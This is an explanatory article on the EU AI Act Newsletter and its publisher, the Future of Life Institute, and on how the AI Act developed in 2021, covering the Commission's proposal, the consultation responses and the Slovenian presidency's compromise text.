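# Risto Uuk's EU AI Act Newsletter and the AI Act's first year, 2021

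## How the newsletter and its website began

*The EU AI Act Newsletter* is a free publication that follows the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. Risto Uuk writes it every two weeks on Substack for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology and lobbies on AI law. FLI also maintains a website about the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

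The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. In 2021 the Act was still a draft, going through stages that few people other than specialists follow. Companies, campaigners and FLI sent the Commission their comments, Slovenia's government began to rewrite the text, and committees of the European Parliament argued over which of them should take charge of it.

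The Commission writes the first draft of EU laws of this kind (for the AI Act, the proposal numbered COM(2021) 206). The draft then goes to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states amend and adopt laws. In Parliament, a lead committee prepares the position on which all the members will vote, and one committee member, the rapporteur, drafts it. In the Council, the presidency rotates among the member states every six months. The member state holding it chairs the meetings and writes compromise texts, which are redrafts meant to bring the other governments closer to agreement. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators bargain over a common text, which becomes law only if both institutions accept it.

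Outsiders who want to know what the law currently says will often find that no single text exists. In *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the Council of the EU (2022) described how it drafted its own version of the AI Act. Slovenia redrafted only Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes. France, which held the presidency next, worked through Articles 8 to 85 and the remaining annexes, and had a complete text ready only in June 2022. For months, anyone who wanted to know the Council's position had to piece it together from partial redrafts and the Commission's original. This account comes from the introduction to the fourth redraft, which is marked LIMITE, meaning that the Council does not routinely release it to the public. Outsiders often depend on someone passing such papers on. For example, Statewatch (2022), a group that monitors civil liberties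 in Europe, published the French text in *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act* after the presidency had circulated it among governments. But a small business that wants to know whether the Act covers its software is unlikely to read Statewatch's website.

### Uuk and FLI in Brussels

FLI expanded to the EU in 2021, the year the AI Act was proposed, by hiring Mark Brakel and Uuk. Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, led the advocacy, and Uuk was the policy researcher. On 31 January 2022, they opened a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online discussion forum, to recruit a third European staff member. They wrote that FLI's two priorities in the EU were to mitigate "the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" and to regulate lethal autonomous weapons.

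Uuk had a degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics and had already worked on AI policy. He had researched trustworthy AI for the European Commission, which later wrote the AI Act proposal, contributed to a World Economic Forum project on good economic futures with AI, and supported research on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. So he knew both the language of EU policymaking and the worries of people who think AI could end in catastrophe, two groups that did not talk much in 2022. In the same thread, Uuk wrote that many academics and policymakers in the EU probably did not think much about the longer-term implications of AI. He thought the practical gap was smaller than it looked, since people concerned with bias and discrimination also had reason to worry about general purpose AI systems, the term then used in drafting for systems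 with many different uses. He saw the small number of people working on these questions as the biggest bottleneck.

### Dating the first issue

The website is older than the newsletter. Uuk's *AI Act timeline* (2021) is dated 24 August 2021, and Uuk's *The AI Act* (2021), the site's page for the law itself, is dated 27 August. Such dates show when an author entered a page into the site's software, so the site may have opened to the public later, but probably not much later. An introduction to the law on the EA Forum, *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care*, was online by 1 October 2021. In a comment beneath it, Uuk recommended "this new website about the AI Act", which he had set up with colleagues at FLI. The comment has no visible date but is older than the recruitment thread of January 2022. He wrote that visitors would find the main text, the annexes, some analyses and the latest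 developments, and he hoped that the general public would use the site as well as people with a closer interest.

The newsletter's start is harder to date. *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021), the institute's general bulletin of 28 September, opened with FLI's recommendations on the Act but mentioned neither the website nor a newsletter about it. The website already had pages by then, so the omission is weak evidence that the newsletter did not yet exist. Its absence from *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* (Jones, 2021), published on 21 December, is even weaker evidence because that bulletin was almost entirely about autonomous weapons. The recruitment thread is better evidence, because Brakel and Uuk listed their European work there for possible applicants, down to a paper on manipulation and a submission on liability rules. They included the website but not the newsletter, although a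 regular publication is the sort of work one would show a future colleague.

Eighteen days later, on 18 February 2022, Jones (2022) invited readers of the *FLI February 2022 Newsletter* to visit "our AI Act site" or subscribe to "Risto's EU AI Act newsletter".

The issue numbers provide a second way to estimate when the newsletter began. Uuk's issue 53 is dated 28 May 2024 in the audio edition, and issue 92 is dated 15 December 2025 in the archive of Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. That makes 39 issues in 566 days, or one every 14.5 days. Counting back from issue 53 at that pace puts issue 1 in early May 2022, more than two months after FLI had begun to collect subscribers. But the earlier issues came out more slowly. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) covers the two weeks up to 12 December 2022, and the average gap between that issue and issue 53 was nearly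 16 days. Counting back from issue 19 is safer because it leaves only 18 gaps to estimate. The table does this at three different paces, the last of which is measured up to issue 115, published on 24 November 2026 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

| Pace taken from | Days per issue | Issue 1 would fall on |
|---|---|---|
| Issues 19 to 53 | 15.7 | 5 March 2022 |
| Issues 53 to 92 | 14.5 | 26 March 2022 |
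| Issues 92 to 115 | 15.0 | 18 March 2022 |

All three dates are two to five weeks after 18 February. Uuk may have skipped a few issues in the first year. A long summer break would raise the average interval between issues to 16.5 days, which is enough to put issue 1 on 18 February. Or FLI may have opened the subscription page some weeks before there was anything to send. The evidence doesn't favor either explanation, but under both, the numbered series began in February or March 2022, about half a year after the website. An unnumbered mailing in 2021 is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

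By the time issue 1 of the newsletter went out, the comment period on the proposal had closed, Slovenia had handed the presidency to France, and Parliament had settled its committee dispute. Readers following those events in 2021 could use the website but almost certainly not the newsletter, which matters to anyone who wants to use the newsletter as a diary of the Act's first year.

### What subscribers get

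Issue 19 is the plainest example of the early format. It has a number and a pair of dates but no headline, and its eight paragraphs are divided between two headings. Two of the paragraphs are under "Legislative Process". The longer one summarises the common position on the Act that the Council had just adopted, including a narrower definition of AI, a ban on social scoring by private as well as public bodies, and an explicit exclusion for military and national security uses. The other explains a draft request from the Commission to the European standards bodies, whose technical standards would later spell out what the law's requirements mean in practice.

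The remaining six paragraphs come under "Analyses", and each summarises one publication or event. Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted more of the AI systems used in migration control to count as high-risk, which would mean the Act allowed them on the market only if they met set requirements. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the draft covered too much, including smartphones and even watercraft whose built-in AI has no safety function. The other four paragraphs cover an opinion from an association of small technology firms in favour of a European AI office, an EU-US roadmap on measuring trustworthiness, a report from a Mozilla event and an overview of the fines. Uuk adds almost no comment of his own. The issue takes about five minutes to read, much less time than it would have taken to find the eight originals.

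The newsletter has kept this pattern while becoming more like a press review. In Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, from 2026, each item has its own headline, and most of the legislative news comes from reporters at POLITICO and Euractiv, whereas issue 19 relied on the institutions' own documents. By issue 115 the first heading has become "Developments", which suits a law now in force. The items there link to the articles and official announcements they summarise. Each issue also has an audio version, and the Substack page is now titled "The EU AI Act: Newsletter & Podcast".

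The newsletter has a large readership for such a narrow subject. A banner on FLI's website gives a figure of more than 40,000 subscribers. Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk*, a contributor's biography, puts it at over 45,000 and adds that the website is among the top results in searches for the AI Act. The banner also calls the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers", which may be true, but the subscriber counts don't show how many of the readers are policymakers.

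### A lobbying organisation as news editor

FLI was trying to change the law that Uuk reported on, and Uuk took part in that effort. The first notice advertising the newsletter, on 18 February 2022, came at the end of an item about his own opinion article in Euractiv, which called for a broader ban on manipulative AI. In March, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told a hearing in Parliament that the Act should impose requirements on general purpose AI systems, which the draft at the time would have exempted. Jones (2022) reported the speech in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* and ended the item by inviting readers to follow the Act through Uuk's newsletter.

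Two months later the French presidency proposed to bring such systems into the law, and *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported this under the headline "France backs major FLI position". Shortly before, Uuk had given parliamentary assistants a presentation on why the EU should regulate these systems, with concrete proposals. According to NEWS.am, which summarised a POLITICO article, FLI influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act, and Google and Microsoft lost arguments to it. Some people in the article feared that FLI was drawing attention away from more pressing problems, but most agreed that it was effective.

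Even so, several things count in the newsletter's favour as a source. Every issue quoted here names FLI as the publisher in its first sentence, and the website's footer gives FLI's number in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that seek to influence the EU institutions. The issues are free to read, and readers can check a summary by following its link.

Issue 19 is also a fair test of Uuk's neutrality, because the Council's common position dealt with general purpose AI systems, FLI's main cause. The Council left the details to later implementing acts, which was softer than the direct obligations Tegmark had argued for. Uuk reported this in one neutral sentence. In the same issue he gave a full paragraph to the Center for Data Innovation, which wanted the law to cover less.

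The case against the newsletter rests mainly on Uuk's selection of items. Readers can use the links to check what he included, but not to find what he left out, which is nearly all of a fortnight's Brussels news. The only analysis of general purpose AI in issue 19 is the summary of Mozilla's event, where speakers wanted obligations on the actors best able to comply, a view close to FLI's own. One item is weak evidence of bias. To establish it, someone would have to count items over many issues and compare them with everything else published in the same weeks.

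Some later issues feature work by Uuk or FLI. In the podcast listing for *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, the summary of issue 78, from May 2025, begins with an argument that Uuk had made with a co-author, Sten Tamkivi. Issue 101 ends by recommending a tool that FLI built. Both issues name those involved, so nobody is deceived, but an editor without a stake might have chosen other items. Readers also get little help in judging the other sources. Issue 19 doesn't identify who funds the groups it summarises, and the line introducing FLI as publisher doesn't mention that FLI lobbies on the Act.

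The website raises a separate difficulty, which is its address. Most people and organisations based in the EU can register a name ending in .eu, while the EU's institutions keep to a domain of their own, and a visitor who arrives from a search engine may well not know the difference. The site's title, "EU Artificial Intelligence Act", does not help. FLI does identify itself in the footer and in Future of Life Institute's *About us*, though in milder terms than Brakel and Uuk used on the EA Forum: the first European priority there is to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence", with no mention of existential risk. (The page has changed since 2021, so the milder wording may reflect a later choice rather than a different audience.)

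Even the footer is missing when other people reuse the material. The Western Balkans Info Hub's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a short description of the law on a regional information portal, credits its source only by the site's title and tagline. Readers would have to visit the site to learn that the source was a lobbying organisation and not the EU.

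## The Commission's proposal and the 304 responses to it

The Commission modelled the AI Act on the EU's rules for products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer has to show that a product meets set requirements before selling it, and national authorities inspect the market afterwards. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the wording to a 2008 decision on product safety. The Commission also wanted the law to protect fundamental rights, and combining this aim with product safety rules led to several of the complaints that followed. Unlike the danger from a faulty power tool, the harm from an AI system often depends on who uses it and for what.

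According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, officials had considered options from a voluntary label to binding requirements for all AI. They chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for most of the rest. The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the first impact assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. They approved a revised version on 21 March 2021, a month before the proposal came out.

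### One system under the rules

The Commission's proposal defined an AI system as software that uses at least one technique listed in an annex and can, for objectives set by people, generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. A program that learns to mark students' essays from ones teachers have already marked would meet this definition. The Commission could update the list of techniques later without proposing a new law.

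In Article 5, the Commission proposed banning systems likely to cause physical or psychological harm by distorting people's behaviour, either through subliminal techniques or by exploiting a group's weaknesses due to age or disability. Public authorities could not score people's trustworthiness if the score led to disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated setting. Police could use real-time biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places only to find victims of crime and missing children, to prevent terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, or to trace suspects in serious crimes. They would normally need a judge or an independent authority to approve each use in advance.

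The essay marker does none of these things. (A ministry that combined marks with behaviour records into a trustworthiness score, and then used it to refuse families housing, would have a problem.)

Under the Commission's proposal, software could be classed as high-risk in two ways. It could be a safety component of a product that already needed an outside inspection, or it could be intended for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covered eight areas, including policing, border control, employment and education. A program for assessing students was high-risk because that use was on the list. The classification depended on the purpose the provider intended for the system. The Commission could add uses to the annex, but only within the eight areas and only if they were at least as risky as those already there.

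The company would then have to manage the program's risks for as long as it was in use. Article 9 would require it to identify the known and foreseeable risks, estimate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them as far as possible, and tell the school about any that remained. It would have to test the program before selling it, against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, such as how far a mark may differ from a teacher's. Because the program affects children, the company would also have to give them specific consideration. Other requirements covered data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

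Nobody outside the company had to check any of this before the program reached a classroom. Providers assessed their own compliance for most uses in Annex III, and only remote biometric identification needed an outside assessor. The Commission argued that the field was moving quickly and that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. In a 2020 consultation, more than half of the respondents with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, had favoured self-assessment combined with later inspections. The company would enter the program in a public EU database, monitor its performance and report serious incidents, and national authorities could investigate it.

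The requirements were also quite general. A provider could choose its own technical solutions or follow standards that specified them. The accuracy required of an essay marker would therefore depend largely on standards that did not yet exist in 2021.

Finally, some systems carried a duty to inform people. Chatbot providers had to make clear to people that they were talking to a machine, and anyone publishing a deepfake had to disclose that it was artificial. Users of software that recognises emotions or categorises people by their biometric data had to tell the people concerned that it was in use. "User" meant whoever operated the system, such as a school rather than its students. All these duties had exceptions, notably for law enforcement.

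Summaries of the proposal differ on how many levels of risk it contained, though the rules they describe are the same. The memorandum has three. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the web page announcing the law, has four because it separates "limited" from "minimal" risk. The Future of Life Institute's introduction to the draft, which directs readers to the institute's AI Act website and newsletter, follows the memorandum and lists unacceptable, high and low risk.

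### Who answered

Within a week of publishing the proposal, the Commission asked for comments. The law firm Cooley's *EU’s artificial intelligence regulation European Commission wants your feedback* (2021) gave the deadline as 22 June and told clients that officials would publish every comment and send a summary to Parliament and the Council. But the consultation stayed open until 6 August. By then the Commission had received 304 responses, according to a briefing by the lawyers Kirk, Righini and colleagues. They came from the large technology companies and many less obvious respondents, including the Council of European Dentists, according to Access Now's *Here’s how to fix the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*.

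The 2020 consultation had drawn 1,215 contributions, four times as many, and a third of those came from individuals. It included a questionnaire, which is much easier to respond to than a draft law.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) submitted its response through Brakel. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) appeared on 4 August, two days before the deadline. The paper's ten recommendations fell into three groups, on the full and future risks of AI, on fundamental rights and on European innovation. A group of researchers, most of them at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, shared FLI's interest in the long term but wrote more like legal drafters. Access Now concentrated on human rights. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, argued on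 behalf of business. The firm and 80 member companies fund CIPL.

All four thought the basic approach was workable, and none wanted the Commission to withdraw the law. They disagreed about how much the law should cover and who should be responsible.

CIPL (2021) began its response with the definition of AI. It argued that the list of techniques would cover a great deal of ordinary software, and that the law should apply only to systems that learn by themselves and adapt over time. The first objection was reasonable, since a program can use a listed technique and still be trivial. But under CIPL's alternative, a company could train an essay-marking program once, freeze it, sell it to every school in a country, and then argue that the law didn't apply because the program no longer adapted, even though an unfair mark would do a student the same harm.

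### Manipulation

CIPL and FLI wanted opposite changes to the ban on manipulation. CIPL objected that terms such as "subliminal techniques" were new to EU law and undefined, and that a broad reading could catch ordinary advertising. It argued that companies might give up harmless products because the penalties for selling a banned system were severe. FLI wanted the ban to cover any manipulation by AI that harmed fundamental rights or seriously distorted people's decisions. It also wanted to include addictive advertising technology, as Eryk told readers of FLI's general bulletin. In January 2022 FLI narrowed its request to two changes. Its *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), for which Uuk was the contact, recommended removing the reference to subliminal techniques and adding harm to society to the harms covered.

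Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's analysis supports FLI's side of this argument. They thought two examples the Commission had used in briefings bordered on the fantastical: an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, and a talking doll that dares a child to do dangerous things. They argued that more ordinary manipulation would usually escape the ban, because the harm builds up gradually and no single event is serious enough to prove. Sellers could also deny any intention to manipulate. Much of what the ban would still cover was already illegal under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices.

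If so, CIPL had little reason to worry about advertising. But it was right that the wording was vague, and FLI's version would not have fixed that, because a company's lawyer would find "seriously distorts human decision-making" at least as hard to apply as the phrase it was meant to replace.

### Systems with many uses

The Commission had written the proposal for systems with a known purpose. FLI used student assessment to show why this was a problem. Eryk wrote that the draft would regulate a program that assesses students, but would not apply if the same program recommended biased teaching materials. The example is open to argument, because Article 9 covered a high-risk system's foreseeable risks, and a strict regulator might have included the risks of a second function. FLI made a stronger general point, that providers have a reason to state a system's purpose narrowly if the stated purpose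 decides how the law treats it.

A model that its developer sells for no particular purpose was a harder case. Suppose the company had built its essay marker on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. In the Cambridge response, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the draft did not make clear whether OpenAI or the company would have to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to settle this before such models dominated the market.

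CIPL also found the text unclear. It argued that the business that puts a model to a particular use should carry the main responsibility, since only that business knows what the use is. A developer cannot assess the risks of using its model to mark essays if it doesn't know the model is being used that way. CIPL made the same case for people who publish open-source code, who might stop sharing it if they were held responsible for everything others did with it.

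FLI replied, in effect, that some faults are in the model before anyone buys it. Its main example, recorded in a reader's note on a Utrecht website about digital ethics, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, was that GPT-3 often produced sentences linking Muslims with shootings, bombs and murder. A small firm selling an essay marker did not cause that and may be unable to detect it, let alone remove it. FLI therefore wanted a complete risk assessment of all a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. A second note on the same website, *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, raises the obvious objection that the possible misuses of a general system are endless.

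Both sides were partly right, because the developer is best placed to test the model and the business using it is best placed to test how it is used. CIPL accepted that developers could give their customers the information needed to comply, but it did not want the law to hold developers responsible for uses they could not control.

FLI and the Cambridge researchers also worried about harm to society that is barely noticeable in any one person's life. FLI's example was political advertising aimed at small groups of voters, and the Cambridge example was a digital assistant that steers its users towards certain products or ideologies. Under the draft, the Commission could not have added such an assistant to the high-risk list if it fell outside the eight areas, however harmful it proved. According to the first Utrecht note, FLI offered little in the way of a practical solution. But Clarke and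 colleagues proposed deleting the line in Article 7 that confined new entries to the eight areas, letting the Commission add systems that posed a substantial risk to society, and making providers evaluate such risks under Article 9.

### Emotions and faces

Access Now's best argument concerned the definition of emotion recognition. The draft defined it as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their "biometric data", a term that EU law reserves for data that can identify a particular person. Access Now (2021) pointed out that software can also infer emotions from heart rate or skin conductance, which do not necessarily identify anyone. If a school gave students wristbands to measure their stress during exams, the supplier could argue that the rules on emotion recognition did not apply. Access Now proposed that the definition instead cover data about physical, physiological or behavioural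 characteristics, whether or not the data could identify someone.

Access Now also objected that the definition of biometric categorisation listed sexual and political orientation alongside hair colour. It guessed that the Commission had taken the idea from Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who had published papers on inferring both orientations from photographs of faces. Its more important objection was that a system that infers people's politics from their faces treats opinions they can change as traits fixed by biology, like the face itself. This objection did not depend on where the idea came from or how accurate the software was. Telling people that a camera has classified them in this way does little to repair the harm, and Access Now wanted to ban such systems along with emotion recognition.

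This strategy was risky because Access Now's new definition covered only categories that one can reasonably infer from bodily data. If lawmakers had accepted the definition but rejected the ban, software that claims to detect political views would have fallen outside the definition, and even the duty to inform people would not have applied to it.

CIPL asked for examples of what counted as emotion recognition. It also argued that remote biometric identification should not automatically be high-risk, because the category might include fingerprint locks on phones and offices. In a joint statement that November, civil society groups demanded a ban on remote identification by anyone, including companies and police, according to Statewatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*. The two sides were partly talking about different things, since unlocking a phone compares one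 person with one stored record, while a station camera compares each passer-by with many.

### Who checks

CIPL welcomed self-assessment and warned that requiring advance approval for every high-risk system would hold back innovation. Its most persuasive argument was about the draft's call for data sets to be complete and free of errors. CIPL replied that no data set is complete or free of errors. People label the examples from which many systems learn, and even experts disagree about the labels. CIPL suggested requiring best efforts or adherence to industry standards instead.

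The Cambridge researchers were wary of leaving such judgements to industry. They imagined a company whose digital health adviser was less accurate for one group of patients. The company could lobby for a measure of fairness that hid the problem while officials and companies were drafting the common specifications, and later adjust its test data until the gap disappeared. Clarke and colleagues wanted the planned European Artificial Intelligence Board and civil society to help write the specifications. CIPL wanted industry to have a more permanent role in the Board, which was meant to bring together national authorities and the Commission.

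They also disagreed about what evidence to use when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. The Commission planned to consider documented allegations of harm. CIPL thought only a final decision by a court or regulator should count. Clarke and colleagues wanted more ways for users, unions and whistleblowers to complain. CIPL's rule would protect companies from false accusations, but it would also make the list very slow to change, because a court can't find that anyone broke a law until there is one that applies.

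Access Now noticed that the draft placed few obligations on the organisations that use AI systems. A provider cannot foresee the conditions in every school that uses its system, so Access Now wanted each user of a high-risk system to assess the system's effects in its own setting. It also wanted the public database to show where such systems were in use. For a student questioning a mark, this change to the database was probably the most useful idea in any of the four responses, because otherwise the database would show that the program existed but not that the school had bought it.

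FLI wanted a right to legal action for people affected by AI decisions, and protection for developers who reported problems. It also proposed letting the Board, advised by a group of experts, change the Act "on its own and without restrictions". The first Utrecht note calls that risky, and it is hard to see why Parliament and the governments would have agreed to give up so much control over their own law.

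### The law reaches the EA Forum

*What is the EU AI Act*, the forum post under which Uuk had recommended FLI's website, was written after its author noticed "no forum posts that would help someone get up to speed". Few of the forum's readers cared much about product regulation for its own sake. The post argued that the law would give Europe institutions with practice in supervising AI before the most powerful systems arrived, and that the EU rarely makes major changes to its flagship laws after they pass. It described the choice as engaging "now or never". One reader replied that institutions set up early might also lock in early mistakes.

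The post was a useful guide to the proposal but got an important point wrong. It said that nobody could deploy AI in a high-risk area "without explicitly getting approval" from national authorities. Under the proposal, providers would have approved most of these systems themselves, including the essay marker. The post also said that the law would not apply to AI that companies develop and use internally, although the draft covered systems that a provider puts into service for its own use.

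The author listed consultation responses from organisations in or near the effective altruism movement, including FLI, and included one from the Center for Data Innovation. A reader was surprised by its inclusion and called the organisation "just a lobbying group for Big Tech". The author admitted not knowing the organisation well, but had included its response because it was well reasoned, its writer was familiar with effective altruism, and the author wanted the post to include a very different view from their own. The author had doubts about the organisation's research, and thought a flaw in the method had inflated its widely cited estimate that the Act would cost €31 billion, although other assumptions lowered the figure. FLI was also lobbying on the Act, but no commenter objected to its inclusion.

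## The Slovenian presidency's compromise text

While companies and campaigners were sending the Commission their comments on the proposal, the member states were examining it in the Council of the EU's working party on telecommunications. Portugal chaired the first meetings, from April to June 2021, and Slovenia took over in July. In a progress report of 22 November, the Council listed eight meetings under Slovenia, at which the Commission presented the whole text in detail, and six online workshops, including one on policing and justice.

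Telecommunications ministers held their first in-depth debate by video link in October. According to the Council of the EU's *Informal video conference of telecommunications ministers, 14 October 2021* (2021), they wanted a single law for all sectors and welcomed the risk-based approach, but thought the scope, the definitions and the rules for law enforcement needed more work. Slovenia promised to deliver a compromise text in November, giving itself about six weeks.

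### Comments from 19 governments

Slovenia had asked the governments for written comments by 26 October on the first 29 articles, which contained the definitions, the bans and most of the duties for high-risk systems. The progress report dates this request to 5 October, but the cover note to the compromise text dates it to 12 October, so governments had either two or three weeks to respond.

Several governments found this too fast, as their comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table dated 18 November, show. Slovakia wrote that it had managed to provide comments but no proposed wording. Denmark was still coordinating its position at home. The Netherlands, whose government had resigned, urged the presidency to put thoroughness and quality before speed.

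The number of replies is uncertain. The progress report gives 18, but the table lists 17 states. A second table, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), which officials updated nine minutes after the first, adds replies from Hungary and Ireland, bringing the total to 19 states, and further comments from France. Perhaps one reply arrived after Slovenia counted them. Germany, the largest member state, is in neither table.

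Much of what Slovenia did next had already come up in the comments. Ireland and the Netherlands thought the definition of AI was too broad, and Ireland worried that it would cover ordinary automated processes. The Netherlands and France wanted the text to exclude national security explicitly. The Commission had told France that national security was by nature outside the law's scope, but France replied that several institutions feared the EU's Court of Justice might disagree.

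Slovenia did not take up the more fundamental objections. The Czech Republic doubted that one law for every sector was the right approach. Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to check whether the EU had the power to regulate areas such as education and national security. It also pointed out that under this kind of law, any use of AI that the Act did not ban or restrict would count as lawful.

### Seven articles out of 85

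Slovenia published its compromise text on 29 November. The Council of the EU document covers Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, with a few related changes elsewhere. According to its cover note, the presidency omitted Articles 8 to 22 because of "time constraints". Slovenia's presidency had only a month left.

The omitted articles included the requirements for high-risk systems, which many governments considered vague or too strict. CIPL's complaint about error-free data also had supporters in the Council, and the progress report calls the requirement for such data "almost impossible to meet in most scenarios". Slovenia redrafted the rules on which systems the law would cover before anyone had redrafted their providers' obligations. Denmark had asked for roughly this order, arguing that governments could not agree on the rest until they agreed on the scope and the definition.

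Ministers reviewed progress on 3 December, when the compromise text was four days old. In the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 3 December 2021* (2021), Boštjan Koritnik, the Slovenian minister responsible, judged "from the initial reactions" that the work was heading in the right direction.

Slovenia does not seem to have issued a second redraft. In a paper that reached the Austrian parliament on 3 December, the Council of the EU asked governments for comments on Articles 30 to 85 to prepare for the next presidency. France issued the next compromise text, on Articles 8 to 15, dated 13 January 2022.

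### What Slovenia changed

| Subject | The Commission's proposal | Slovenia's text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Software that uses a listed technique and generates outputs for objectives set by people | A system that also infers how to achieve those objectives "using learning, reasoning or modelling" |
| National security | No exclusion, except for exclusively military systems | Excludes systems developed or used exclusively for national security |
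| Research | No general exclusion | Excludes systems built solely for scientific research, and research that does not lead to a product |
| Social scoring | Bans it for public authorities and those acting for them | Bans it for private companies as well |
| General purpose AI systems | No separate rules | Exempts them until someone gives them a regulated purpose |

Slovenia narrowed the definition to exclude traditional software. The law would still apply to the essay marker, because it works out for itself how to give a mark. It would probably not apply to a spreadsheet that averages a student's marks using a formula someone typed in. The word "modelling" leaves some doubt, since fitting a line through past exam results is also modelling. Slovenia did not adopt CIPL's suggestion to count only systems that keep adapting.

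The definition still depended on the Commission's list of techniques. The progress report describes the list as refined, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald told clients in *Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation* that the techniques had not changed.

Malgieri and Tiani (2021) criticised the national security exclusion in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, an analysis for the Brussels Privacy Hub, a university research centre. They warned that face recognition built for national security would escape even the limits in Article 5, and that its developers might not consider safeguards from the start. The preamble made this worse because it stated that the law would apply to a military system once someone used it for other purposes, but had no matching sentence for national security systems. A police force that took over an intelligence service's software could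 therefore have argued that the law did not cover the software.

Malgieri and Tiani also worried about the research exclusion, because researchers who test emotion recognition on people can violate their rights without selling a product. They suggested giving researchers access to regulatory sandboxes, supervised test schemes in which authorities could suspend some of the rules. Slovenia's text required research to follow recognised ethical standards only in the preamble, not in the articles.

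They were more positive about the text on social scoring. Slovenia's version would have stopped private landlords, as well as ministries, from refusing families housing because of a trustworthiness score. The preamble left room for lawful evaluations with a specific purpose, and another law firm, Sidley, wrote in *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* that this might allow insurers to assess applicants' finances. Slovenia also added insurance to the high-risk list, so an insurer's system would still have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

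Slovenia also strengthened the ban on manipulation. The ban now applied if a system harmfully distorted someone's behaviour, whether or not anyone intended this, and it protected people who were vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. The preamble mentioned harms that accumulate over time. These changes addressed two of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's main complaints. But Slovenia kept the reference to subliminal techniques, and two months later FLI asked lawmakers to remove it.

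Slovenia's text let the police use live face recognition against threats to critical infrastructure, and took software that searches large data sets for patterns of crime off the high-risk list. Malgieri and Tiani feared that such software would find false correlations and lead to unnecessary arrests. The text also tightened the rule for emergencies. Police who started using face recognition in an emergency would have to request authorisation while they were using it, not afterwards, and stop at once if the judge refused.

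### Who would have had duties under Article 52a

Slovenia's most consequential addition was Article 52a, on general purpose AI systems. The preamble described these as systems able to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, translating or answering questions. Under the article, selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the law. Anyone who sold it under their own name for a regulated purpose, used it for such a purpose, or built it into a system with such a purpose would count as the provider and take on the provider's duties.

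Under the compromise text, OpenAI would have had no duties, such as assessing GPT-3's risks, testing it or registering it, if it sold access to the model or published it as open source without specifying a purpose for it. A company that built an essay marker on GPT-3 would have had all the duties of a high-risk provider, whether or not it modified the model. If the company had built a crossword game instead, neither it nor OpenAI would have had high-risk duties. OpenAI would have become a provider only if it sold or used GPT-3 for a regulated purpose itself, for instance by marketing its own essay marker.

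Article 52a would also have applied to some users who did not know they were providers. A school that marked essays directly with GPT-3, for example, would have been using a general purpose system for a high-risk purpose. Under a literal reading of the article, the school was the provider and had the same duties as a software firm.

The company would also have struggled, because it had to show that its training data met the law's standards and OpenAI had chosen most of that data. According to the preamble, developers of general purpose systems "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the businesses that used them, but Article 52a contained no such duty. If OpenAI had declined to describe its data, the company could have looked for another supplier or given up the product.

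Slovenia had at least answered Clarke and colleagues' question about who was responsible. Its answer was close to CIPL's and the opposite of FLI's.

Ministers could easily have missed that the original developer of a general purpose system would be exempt. The cover note to the compromise text stated this, but the progress report to ministers said that whoever specified a purpose for such a system would be its provider, without spelling out the developer's exemption.

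### Reactions to the article

McCann FitzGerald's summary of the changes does not mention the article on general purpose systems, while Sidley told clients that such systems would be outside the Act. Central European Times, in *Progress report pushes EU’s AI Act forward* (2021), misread the phrase about selling under one's own name or trademark and reported that the rules would apply to such systems if they were "trademarked" or part of a regulated system. Malgieri and Tiani thought developers would get more clarity and fewer burdens, but warned that the exemption could become a "slippery slope" towards gaps in protection and weaker duties at the design stage. Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text*, found that much of the original proposal remained, though with some significant changes.

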